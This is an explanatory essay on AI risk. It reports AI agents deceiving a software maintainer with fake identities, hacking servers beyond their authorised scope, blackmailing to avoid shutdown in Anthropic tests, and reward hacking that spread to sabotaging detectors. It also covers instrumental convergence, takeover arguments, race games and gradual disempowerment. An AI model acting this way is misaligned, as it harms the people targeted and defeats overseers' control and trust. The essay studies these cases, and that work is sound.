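In the worst sequence, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

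Nobody had told the agent to deceive people, and AISI thinks deception emerged as a way of completing the task. Some of the instructions were faulty and made the challenge appear to have no permitted solution. But agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve it properly, so fixing the faulty instructions would not be enough to prevent the behavior.

AISI draws only cautious conclusions from a few events in unusual conditions. It cannot yet say when the agents understood that they were dealing with the real world, or how far they believed they were in an invented test. A system trained on thousands of simulated companies has some reason to treat the next one as simulated too. This could explain why an agent would attack a real person without being willing to harm one, but the attack would be just as dangerous to that person.

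### Does "no malice" describe it?

Nothing published so far suggests malice in the strict sense, that any agent wanted to harm Hugging Face for its own sake. The agents were interested in the company only because its servers might hold useful information. One agent gained the ability to delete the company's machines and chose not to use it. METR found that the agents' reasoning about deception concerned automated checks far more often than it concerned people.

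OpenAI had asked the agents to hack and had removed the filters that would normally stop them, so describing them as harmless assistants that spontaneously took up crime is also misleading. Their choice of target was the surprise. That choice does not reveal a mysterious new drive, though whoever they attacked is still entitled to complain.

Saying there was "no malice" is misleading if it suggests that the attack was an innocent mistake. METR found strong evidence that agents often recognised their conduct as unintended, although it checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for this. One agent wrote that "the user only authorizes target server", which excluded Hugging Face's systems. Another acknowledged that the attack was outside its scope but carried on, giving its reasons as "task impossible, peers doing it". The attack is a clear case of misalignment under DeepMind's classification, and the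 agents' knowledge meets an ordinary standard as well as the classification's very loose one.

The law's grades of fault fit better, because they treat the means a person chooses as intended. If people had done this, a court would easily find that they meant to break in. Students who burgle an examiner's office to read the marking scheme likewise intend the burglary, even though they bear the examiner no ill will.

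Whether a model can have legal intent is a separate and unsettled question. The evidence about the agents' motives comes largely from their written reasoning, and AISI's results show how incomplete such text can be, so not every sentence can be taken as a reliable account of motive. But the reasoning and the actions mostly agree here, and an agent that writes that a target is out of bounds and then attacks it has at least processed that restriction.

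Nobody at OpenAI wanted the attack, so the staff did not act with malice or direct intent either. Negligence is harder to rule out. On 27 June an automatic alert led staff to an earlier ExploitGym run in which agents were using an improvised message board, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. In early July the company found that agents had taken control of an internal server. It made repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, the day before the main message board appeared. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not yet understand the significance of the messages, and concedes that with hindsight some early signals could have prompted a faster response. To decide whether OpenAI was negligent, a court would ask whether a careful company would have understood those signals at the time.

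Of the 100 agents whose reasoning METR examined, 66 gave a broader interest in obtaining credentials or shared infrastructure as a reason for joining the attack. That interest is hard to explain by how a single test was scored. Credentials and infrastructure are useful for almost any goal, and some theorists had long expected capable machines to pursue them without any hostility.

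## The argument that an indifferent machine is dangerous

In March 2008 the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro told a conference in Memphis that even a chess-playing robot could do harm. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript he later published, describes a powerful robot whose only goal is to play chess. It can't play while it is off, so it would try to stop anyone from unplugging it. It would also break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources that might help it play. The robot would have no wish to hurt anybody, but its goal would give it no reason to avoid doing so.

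Omohundro and later the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this into an argument that a machine could cause a catastrophe without any hostility. It has four premises. A system can be highly capable whatever its goal is. Resources and continued operation are useful for almost any goal. Training does not reliably give a system the goal its developers intended. A capable enough system could get its way even if people objected.

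These premises need different kinds of support. Philosophers can debate through reasoning alone whether intelligence and goals are independent, but only experiments can show what training does to a model. The claim that a machine could prevail over people is a forecast about systems that nobody has built.

### Intelligence and goals

Bostrom (2012) named the premise about goals the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. The thesis is that, in principle, a system of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding the means to an end. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system might be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

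Bostrom thinks a machine could plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty it takes to understand moral facts, even if such facts exist and anyone who fully understood them would act on them. This is his reply to the objection that a truly intelligent being would see what is right and do it. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man who cares about future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still plan very efficiently, for example by booking all his dental work for Tuesdays.

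Bostrom's thesis is about which minds are possible. If it is right, nobody can assume that a more intelligent machine will be kinder, but it doesn't follow that an alien or destructive goal is likely. Developers train models on human writing and then reward helpful answers, which surely makes some goals much more likely than others.

### The paperclip maximiser

Bostrom's most famous example is a machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If it were powerful enough, it would continue long after anyone had a use for more paperclips, and eventually it would take the metal, energy and land that people need to live. It would do this to make more paperclips, not because it hated people.

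The Breakthrough Journal essay calls the example "farcical", which would be fair if it were a forecast, but it is not one. The example works even if the machine understands its instructions. The machine might know that its owner wanted only a few boxes, but that knowledge would change nothing unless its goal included doing what the owner wanted.

The example challenges the belief that a machine with a harmless goal must be harmless, since one conceivable case is enough to refute a general rule. But it assumes a machine with enormous power and a single goal that has no upper limit. Wiener's bottle factory has an equally bad purpose, but its owner can still turn it off. Anyone who applies the example to a real system therefore has to show that the system has similar power and a similar goal.

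### Why most goals favour survival and resources

An instrumental goal is something a system pursues because it helps with other goals. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that a few such goals would help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

Almost any task gives an agent a reason to avoid being switched off. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of completing its task if it keeps running and no chance if somebody switches it off. If there is a 50% chance that somebody will, its chance of success is 45%. If it can disable the switch and reduce the risk of a shutdown to 10%, its chance of success rises to 81%. The calculation is the same whether the task is curing a disease or counting grains of sand, and it doesn't assume that the agent fears death.

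The result would be different if the agent's goal gave enough weight to obeying its operator, if tampering with the switch made failure more likely, or if the agent expected to finish before anyone reached the switch. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) allows for such cases by defining "drives" as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

Bostrom finds the word "drive" unhelpful because it suggests an urge. He points out that nobody has a drive to fill in a tax return, but most people do it because not filing would get in the way of nearly everything else they want.

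The same reasoning gives an agent a motive to protect its final goal, because it is less likely to achieve that goal if someone gives it a different one. Bostrom thinks this may matter more for software than survival does, since a program that can copy itself has little need to preserve any one copy. He also describes exceptions. For example, an agent might change its goals to become a more trustworthy partner if others could inspect them.

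Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, rejects this argument. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. Humans evolved such drives because our ancestors competed to survive and reproduce. Machines have no such history, so they will have a drive to survive only if somebody builds it into them.

The point that intelligence brings no particular motive with it is a good reply to the *Terminator* films, but it doesn't answer Bostrom, who agrees with it. He argues only that a machine would seek to survive as a means to its other goals. In Stuart Russell's version, a robot sent to fetch coffee can't fetch it if it is dead. LeCun replied, in a public exchange with Russell in 2019, that only a remarkably stupid designer would give a very powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. The disagreement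 is therefore largely about whether developers can reliably install those safeguards.

### The blackmail tests of 2025

The best-known experiments on whether AI systems protect themselves began with Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4. Nolan (2025) reported in *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair* that the model often resorted to blackmail when threatened with shutdown.

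Palat's *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* describes one version of the test, in which the model worked for a fictional company called Summit Bridge and had access to its email. Some messages indicated that the company would shut the model down, and others suggested that Kyle Johnson, the executive responsible, was having an affair. The researchers had also instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions. In some versions of the test, the model tried to use blackmail to avoid being shut down in up to 96% of runs.

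That percentage is much less alarming than it sounds, because the researchers built the situation to produce the behaviour. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lessons from a Chimp* that the researchers acknowledge this in their supplementary material. The scenario put the model under strong pressure and closed off other ways of meeting its goal. The result shows that the model can produce blackmail, but it is weak evidence of how often a model would do so in ordinary work. If such a situation arose once in ten million sessions, a 96% rate would mean roughly one blackmail attempt in ten million sessions.

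Summerfield and colleagues, who work at AISI, compare research on AI "scheming" to attempts in the 1970s to teach sign language to chimpanzees, in which some trainers unwittingly prompted the signs they hoped to see. A better experiment on how models respond to shutdown would include a harmless version of the same conflict. For example, a model might be told to recommend one dessert and then learn that another is better. If it wavered as much over desserts as over its own shutdown, the cause would probably be contradictory instructions rather than a wish to survive.

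These critics of the tests want better methods because they take the danger seriously. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) likewise criticises the tests for being too unlike real use, but concludes that the research still appears to point to concerning behaviour.

NDTV's *Why Did Claude AI Try To Blackmail An Executive?* reports Anthropic's claim that retraining reduced the blackmail rate to about 3%, and that no model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the company's tests. Anthropic says demonstrations of good behaviour were not enough. It had more success teaching the model why blackmail was wrong, including through exercises in which the model gave advice on ethical dilemmas.

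This counts against the idea that every capable system will resist being shut down, but a perfect score on a famous test is hard to interpret because models may recognise the scenario. In 2025, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed much less often when it stated that it was in a test than when it stated that the situation was real. The same doubt applies to newer tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they can tell that they are being evaluated.

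The blackmail is also weaker evidence for instrumental convergence than it first appears. Anthropic now attributes it mainly to text about evil, self-preserving AI in the training data. If that is right, the model may have been imitating a familiar story rather than reasoning that survival would help it do its job. The agents that attacked Hugging Face fit the theory better, since many of them sought credentials and infrastructure as means to other goals.

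### Imitation and volition

Some critics think all such behaviour is imitation. The Breakthrough Journal essay argues that there is little evidence the Hugging Face agents acted "of their own volition". Like OpenAI, it traces the attack to cheating that training had rewarded, and adds that the agents were copying tactics human hackers have long used.

That is a plausible account of how the behaviour arose, but it offers little protection from the behaviour itself. None of the argument's four premises is about volition. A system that has learned to pursue an outcome, and to find another route when the first is blocked, can do the same damage whether or not it wants anything in the way a person does. Researchers can also measure this behaviour without determining what goes on inside the system. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), which uses a similar email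 scenario, classifies responses by the emails a model sends and the decisions it makes, without considering its private reasoning.

Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly but does not attack anyone after the show. A performance in one scenario is a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere, which is a good reason not to generalise from the blackmail tests. But the comparison is less comforting when a model has access to a real email account, because if it plays a blackmailer, a real person receives the threat.

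The Breakthrough Journal writers also call misalignment incoherent, because people use the word both when a model follows instructions, such as a request to help make a bioweapon, and when it ignores them. The word is used loosely, but DeepMind's scheme already calls the first case misuse and the second misalignment. The writers' point that people disagree about what AI should do is stronger, though a paperclip maximiser would serve no faction's interests.

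The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that has long warned of human extinction from AI, expects goal-directed behaviour to become more pronounced. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) calls such behaviour very likely in artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses people in every capacity. MIRI reasons that a machine can't carry out a long, difficult project without steering towards a result and dealing with obstacles. Developers are trying to build that ability because customers will pay for it.

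### How training can install the wrong goal

An AI system can learn the wrong goal even when its developer gives it the right reward. This is called goal misgeneralisation, and it differs from reward hacking, where the reward itself is flawed. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a case where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

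Their main example is *CoinRun*, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward only for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

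"Get the coin" and "go right" produced the same score in every training level, so the reward did not distinguish between them. Going right was apparently easier to learn.

An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it often, so the raw success rate is misleading. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same problem, found that a standard agent picked up the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The standard agent did not seek out the coin, and the small difference might come entirely from it being better at staying alive.

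Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to open chests, which requires keys. Keys earned no reward themselves, but they were scarce in training, so collecting them was always useful. In a test with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless. It had learned to pursue keys as an end in themselves, not just as a means of opening chests. This is a small example of what Bostrom's critics doubt could happen, although collecting spare keys is very different from seeking power.

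Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the *CoinRun* agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere.

These results are encouraging, but they depended on somebody noticing that the coin's position mattered. For a general-purpose assistant, the equivalent confusion might be between doing what people want and doing what people approve of. Those goals differ only when people can't check the work properly, and developers can't reliably produce training examples for that case because they don't know the right grade either.

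### From cheating to wider misalignment

Training a language model on one kind of task can also affect its behaviour elsewhere. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on some of the company's real programming tasks, where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to behave badly in tests unrelated to passing programming tasks. It cooperated with malicious users, pretended to share its developers' aims, and in 12% of attempts at one task tried to sabotage code for detecting reward hacking.

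Preventing the cheating also prevented the wider misalignment, and more varied safety training helped. A more surprising remedy, which researchers call inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case. The model still cheated almost all the time, but its misalignment elsewhere fell by 75 to 90%. A plausible explanation is that the model had associated cheating with being a bad character, and permission broke that association, much as people don't take a punch in a boxing ring as a sign that someone is violent at home.

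Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect outside Anthropic using Llama-3.3-70B, a model whose weights are public. They broke the tests for 103 programming problems so that an honest solution would fail, and gave the model hints about cheats, such as ending the program before the tests could run. They then measured misalignment with an automated auditor and two scenarios. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop the company from installing a monitoring system. In the other, it could frame a human trader for breaking the rules so that the firm would expand the model's role.

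The model became clearly more misaligned only in the runs where it learned to cheat. With inoculation prompting, the models that cheated scored about the same as those that never had.

Jose and Stastny then tried to give the model the same excuse in advance by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model appeared to adopt this view. Its outputs praised reward hacking, defended the view in debate and approved of the model's own cheating. But once it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than a model trained without the documents. The combined scores, where higher is worse, ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 with the documents and from 0.25 to 0.36 without them. If the documents made no difference, the scores would separate this completely less than 1% of the time.

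This result is discouraging for anyone hoping to install safeguards by training. The model professed the intended belief, so its developers would have had good reason to think they had succeeded, yet later training pushed it the other way. The finding comes from only four or five runs of each kind, on one model and one set of tasks, and Jose and Stastny think more extensive or better-designed training might work.

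Learning to cheat does not always lead to wider misalignment. Jose and Stastny note that an earlier replication by Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. Open models trained on a broader range of exploitable programming tasks have also learned to cheat habitually with essentially no wider misalignment. Nobody yet knows why the results differ. The evidence supports the premise that training is unreliable, but not the stronger view that it inevitably produces a malign character.

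### Could a machine prevail?

A badly aligned system is much less dangerous if people can stop it. MIRI expects that they won't be able to, because it sees no reason for AI progress to halt at human ability. Within a year, computers went from never beating the weakest professional Go players to never losing to the best. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and developers can enlarge a computer far more easily than evolution can enlarge a brain. MIRI also expects AI systems to speed up their own improvement.

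These are good reasons to expect machines that think better than people, but such machines would not necessarily be able to overpower people. Go has fixed rules and gives both players the same pieces, whereas in a real conflict a brilliant strategist with no money, allies or access to anything may lose to a mediocre one with far more resources.

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor base their main objection to this argument on the difference between a system's capability and its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. Power depends partly on what people allow a system to do. They expect organisations to require a system to perform well on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, and a machine that took instructions as literally as the paperclip maximiser would fail long before anyone put it in charge of a steel industry.

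The weakness of this reply is that it assumes a system will behave in minor tasks as it would in important ones. The paperclip machine in Bostrom's example understands what people want, so it could pass the early tests in order to gain more resources. A system may also gain power without permission, as agents did at Hugging Face. But the company shut them out within days, which is some evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view that defences and institutions matter.

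Neither side can settle this with present systems, because both can only judge how long defenders will keep that advantage as models improve. Someone could also accept every earlier premise and still think that people will keep enough control over electricity, money and machinery to win.

### Possible, probable and irreversible harm

People who argue about indifferent machines often defend claims of very different strength. The weakest is that an indifferent system can do serious harm. One real case is enough to establish this, and the attack on Hugging Face is a reasonable example.

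Showing that such systems would probably cause a catastrophe is much harder, because the probability depends on how often training goes wrong, how much access the affected systems have and how often somebody notices in time. MIRI nevertheless considers human extinction the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present techniques. It may be right, but experiments involving coins and fictional executives can't establish a probability for machines that don't exist. The improvement in the blackmail tests doesn't rule out the danger either, because developers could train against that failure only after they had found it.

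Harm becomes irreversible only if people also lose the ability to correct the mistake. Disagreement over how likely that is does the most to explain why the two camps recommend different precautions. If early failures are small and recoverable, developers can learn from them, as engineers learned from boiler explosions and plane crashes. But if the first serious failure involves a system that can resist correction, developers may not get a second attempt, so it would make sense to demand much stronger evidence of safety beforehand. Narayanan and Kapoor expect plenty of warning from smaller failures, while MIRI fears that a system could look safe until it was too capable to stop.

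A mistake can become permanent even if the machine doesn't resist human control. A company that has dismissed everyone who knew how to do the work may have to keep the machine running, even if the off switch works.

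## Harm from competition and gradual change, with no one at fault

If a company's rivals replace their staff with AI and cut their prices, the company may go bankrupt unless it does the same. Its managers need not be greedy or careless, and the AI may do exactly what they bought it for. But if every company in the industry dismisses the people who know how to do the work, nobody will be left who can check the AI or take over in an emergency, even though no manager chose that outcome.

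One company that kept its experts would hardly reduce an industry's dependence on AI, so the risk is structural by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test. Their example from nuclear strategy involves no malfunction. If AI helps one state track another's hidden missiles and submarines, the second state has a reason to strike first in a crisis, before it loses the ability to strike back. Both states may want only to defend themselves, and any war that follows might not involve AI.

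The result of the test can depend on how one asks the question. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes the official finding that a single very large sell order set off the automated selling in the flash crash of 2010. Without that order, the market presumably would not have crashed that afternoon. But the market was full of programs that reacted to one another's sales, and another large order might have caused a crash a month later, so one seller's restraint could have prevented that crash without making crashes much less likely in general.

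*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post co-written by Jess Whittlestone, recommends treating structure as a way of looking at any risk, not as a separate category. On this view, it is more useful to ask how much changing the incentives would reduce a particular risk than to ask what share of AI risk is structural, a question that makes little sense if every risk can be looked at this way.

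### A race between two laboratories

In a hypothetical example, two laboratories are developing the same kind of AI, and each can work carefully or fast. Success is worth 8 points, which they split evenly if they choose the same speed. If only one goes fast, it gets all 8. Each laboratory that goes fast also adds a 10% chance of a disaster in which each laboratory would lose 20 points, so it lowers the expected result for both by 2 points.

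| One laboratory's choice | Its result if the rival is careful | Its result if the rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 4 | −2 |
| Fast | 6 | 0 |

Going fast raises a laboratory's result from 4 to 6 if its rival is careful, and from −2 to 0 if its rival is fast. Each laboratory therefore goes fast whatever it expects the other to do. Both end up with 0, although each would have had 4 if both had been careful. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

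Neither laboratory wants a disaster, and neither has misjudged the danger. A laboratory that speeds up gains 4 from the prize and loses 2 to the extra risk. Its rival loses 4 from the prize and another 2 to extra risk. The laboratory that speeds up doesn't count that loss of 6 in its decision, or the harm a disaster would do to people outside the two laboratories.

With two laboratories, the race fits the structural test only loosely, because if one slowed down, the chance of disaster would fall from 20% to 10%. If ten laboratories each added 2 percentage points, one laboratory's restraint would reduce the total only from 20% to 18%. Even with two, restraint may not last, because a careful laboratory with a fast rival gets no prize and still bears some of the risk. Its board could easily replace the director who chose to be careful.

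People in this race can also be at fault. A director who knowingly adds a 10% chance of disaster looks reckless by the law's definition, unless the benefits justify the risk. The rival's behaviour explains the choice but doesn't obviously excuse it. The example shows that people can create a serious danger without malice, and that punishing one director would leave the next with the same incentives.

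The result also depends on the numbers. If each laboratory would lose more than 40 in a disaster, a 10% chance of one would outweigh the 4 to be gained from speed, and both would slow down without outside pressure. Laboratories that disagree only about the size of the danger could therefore behave very differently.

### What enforcement and agreements change

Suppose a regulator fines each fast laboratory 3. A laboratory that goes fast alone now gets 3, less than the 4 it would get by being careful. If its rival is fast, it gets −3 by going fast too and −2 by being careful. Being careful is now the better choice whatever its rival does, so nobody has to pay the fine. Any fine above 2 would work if the regulator caught every offender, but a regulator that caught only half of them would need a fine above 4.

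A promise to be careful doesn't remove the incentive to speed up, because a laboratory that trusts its rival to keep the promise still gets 6 by breaking its own, rather than 4 by keeping it. Verification helps if each laboratory can see at once when the other speeds up, and would then speed up as well. Neither can then expect to be fast alone, so the choice is between both being careful, for 4 each, and both being fast, for 0 each. Slow inspections help much less, because a laboratory that cheats might win the prize before anybody notices.

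Within a country, courts and regulators can bind every competitor at once, though Zwetsloot and Dafoe think the biggest obstacle is usually that regulators lack resources and competence. Rival countries have no common authority. Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, expected his country to adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage from "operating at machine speed". An adversary could have the same policy, and each country might then adopt the weapons because of a mistaken report that the other had done so.

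To make an international agreement work, countries must agree on what the problem is and where to draw the line, and they need a way to detect and punish breaches. This is hard for competitors, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that countries have managed it even in tense times. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

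### When rivalry makes a race dangerous

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, allow for more than two teams and for any degree of caution. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. It then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

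Success is worth 1 to the winning team and 1 − *e* to the others, where *e* stands for enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose none of the *n* teams knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level *s* by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by about *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing. Each team wins one time in *n*, and when it does, the cut adds *ε* to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. If *µ* is at least *en*, every team chooses complete safety.

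With two teams, a *µ* of 1 and full enmity, the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. But if the two teams' enmity falls by half, the race becomes completely safe. Competition in this model is dangerous only under certain conditions, such as many teams, strong enmity or a technology in which cutting corners counts for more than skill. This is the main difference from the invented race, where going fast is always to a laboratory's advantage. Also, only the winner's safety level affects the risk in this model, whereas in the invented race both laboratories add to the danger if they go fast.

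Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know their capabilities. In the example with two teams and full enmity, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67%, whether each team learns only its own capability or both teams' capabilities are public. When capabilities are public, the leading team knows the size of its lead. If that lead is only 0.1, the team chooses a safety level of 0.1 to stay in front, and the chance of disaster is 90%.

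This complicates the case for verification. Inspectors would need to learn how careful each laboratory is without telling its rivals how close they are to overtaking it. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can also interfere with the trust an agreement requires.

The percentages describe the model, not any real laboratory. The model assumes that the first AI will be extremely powerful and that every precaution slows a team down. Neither assumption is certain, and hospitals or airlines might well pay more for a system that a careful developer had tested. The weaker the trade-off between safety and success, the less reason teams have to skip precautions.

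### Three gradual scenarios

A race may end in a disaster on a particular day. Some researchers worry more about a decline that has no such day.

The first half of *What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, extends the problem of proxy objectives to a whole society. AI makes it much easier to improve what people can measure, such as profits or the number of reported crimes, than what they actually want, such as useful products or safe streets. Organisations that use AI do well by those measures and grow. People gradually lose track of what the systems are doing, and so lose the ability to change course. In this type of story, according to *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, competent people with no ill intent hand over control because they could not otherwise compete economically or militarily.

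In 2025, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguished two kinds of existential risk from AI. Decisive risk comes from an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent machine. Accumulative risk comes from many smaller harms that wear down a society's resilience until it collapses under a shock it could once have survived. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises her main scenario, in which manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights slowly converge. For example, a country whose citizens no longer believe any official announcement might cope badly with a cyberattack on its power grid. Chin compares this kind of risk with the flash crash, because automated trading took years to spread but the market fell within minutes.

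The same year, Jan Kulveit and colleagues described "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose influence over society without any collapse. Economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they depend on people to work, create and fight. AI weakens that dependence as it takes over each role. In this scenario, companies replace their workers and then their managers, AI-generated material increasingly shapes the culture, and the state becomes an efficient bureaucracy that no longer needs its citizens' participation. These losses can reinforce one another, since people who earn less may also have less political influence to protect their incomes.

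Gradual disempowerment would be harder to recognise than Kasirzadeh's collapse. A disempowered country might look rich and well run if judged by its output. Each AI system could be following its operator's instructions even as the country's institutions stopped serving the public.

### Would people let it happen?

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, doubts that people would let all this happen without resisting. He objects that the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the harm worse but none that limits it. They include little about strikes, protests and political conflict, which have repeatedly accompanied major technological change. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America demanded rules on the use of AI in its industry.

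Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union may cope with job losses better than the United States because it has stronger regulation and worker protection, which makes a single worldwide decline less plausible. Fear of advanced AI may change politics before the technology arrives, much as a rumour of bankruptcy can ruin a sound bank. He uses "social singularity" to mean the point at which such anticipation becomes powerful enough to redirect AI development.

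These are good reasons to doubt that the decline will be smooth, but much weaker reasons to expect it to end well. The machine-breakers lost, and Jedlička says that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived and that present protests are too small to stop the spread of AI. He adds that a failed revolt can entrench the existing order, and he thinks violent conflict is a real possibility. He also warns that societies' luck in avoiding traps so far doesn't guarantee that they will avoid the next one, because AI could be cleverer than people.

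The strongest reply to him is that resistance depends on leverage. A strike works because the employer can't do without the strikers, and a government may fall if its soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues describe the loss of this kind of power. Jedlička notes that they assume an AI-enhanced security force could hold off a revolution, and he is right that they need to defend the assumption. But if it holds, history is a poor guide, because someone still needed most of the people who rebelled in the past.

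Resistance would therefore be most effective early. Jedlička points out that many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than earlier workers were. They have that advantage only while their employers still depend on them.

### How gradual harm becomes permanent

Slow harm at least gives people time to notice it. In 1974 scientists proposed that chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals common in refrigerators and air conditioners, might be destroying the ozone layer. Nobody had intended to damage it, and no manufacturer could have saved it alone. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals, and it took effect in 1989.

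AI would probably be harder to correct in this way. Scientists could measure ozone, and manufacturers could switch chemicals without giving up refrigeration. No comparable instrument measures how much influence people have over their institutions. Chin also notes that the danger in the gradual case comes from capable general-purpose AI, which is largely something people want. Fossil fuels may be a closer comparison, because economies already depended on them by the time the damage to the climate was clear.

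Still, a harm can be slow, widespread and hard to reverse without being existential. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people may recover even from a severe catastrophe, so an argument for existential risk has to explain why they could never recover. Mass unemployment, for example, would be dreadful, but voters could still respond to it as long as elections worked and the state obeyed the result.

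Gradual change could become hard to reverse in several ways. People might lose the skills they need to run essential services, or a small group might control security forces that no longer depend on human recruits. Competition could also trap a country that wanted to turn back. If it gave up AI while its rivals kept theirs, it could fall behind, like a careful laboratory with a faster rival. Each of these claims needs its own evidence. Kasirzadeh's "boiling frog" metaphor doesn't provide any, and it is inaccurate because real frogs generally jump out as the water heats.

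The gradual and sudden routes can also reinforce each other. Dependence on AI may leave institutions less able to withstand a disaster, and a disaster may push people to hand more control to AI. A shock that humanity would otherwise survive could destroy it if people have already lost the means to recover.

### Which harms companies disclose

Societies can correct a slow harm only if somebody records it and somebody has a reason to act. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must use their filings to tell investors about material risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these filings cover the harms that AI systems actually cause.

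The study collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases, dating from January 2016 to early September 2026, and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. A language model sorted the incidents and the AI risks in the filings into the 24 risk types of MIT's AI Risk Repository. Its labels agreed closely with a human coder's on samples of 100 incidents and 100 filing passages. Only 1,901 incidents could be compared with filings from both before and after the event, mainly because 6,771 of the 9,001 involved no company registered with the SEC.

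For half of the 1,901 incidents, the company disclosed that type of risk neither beforehand nor in its next regular filing. Filings covered 67% of system failures, such as false information, unreliable performance and security flaws, but only four of the 169 cases (2%) that Allmendinger and colleagues call social system harms. These harms are damage to the information people share, disinformation and mass surveillance, and the concentration of power.

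In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned investors about "harmful content". The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80%, but no Alphabet filing before or after mentioned that type of risk.

Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies mention a harm in their filings when someone can make them pay for it. A person who suffers discrimination can complain or sue, but damage to public debate rarely gives any one person a claim. They did not measure what the incidents cost, so they can't rule out that some companies left out risks that mattered to investors. But their explanation fits the pattern within individual companies. Alphabet, for example, had disclosed the relevant risk in advance for 66% of its system failures and for none of its social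 system harms.

The 2% figure depends on how the risks are categorized. When the researchers replaced the 24 risk types with seven broader domains, coverage of social system harms rose to 42%, while coverage of system failures stayed at 67%. They defend the narrower types by arguing that a warning about inaccurate chatbots should not count as a warning about damage to a country's whole supply of information. That is reasonable, but the gap is much smaller with the broader domains.

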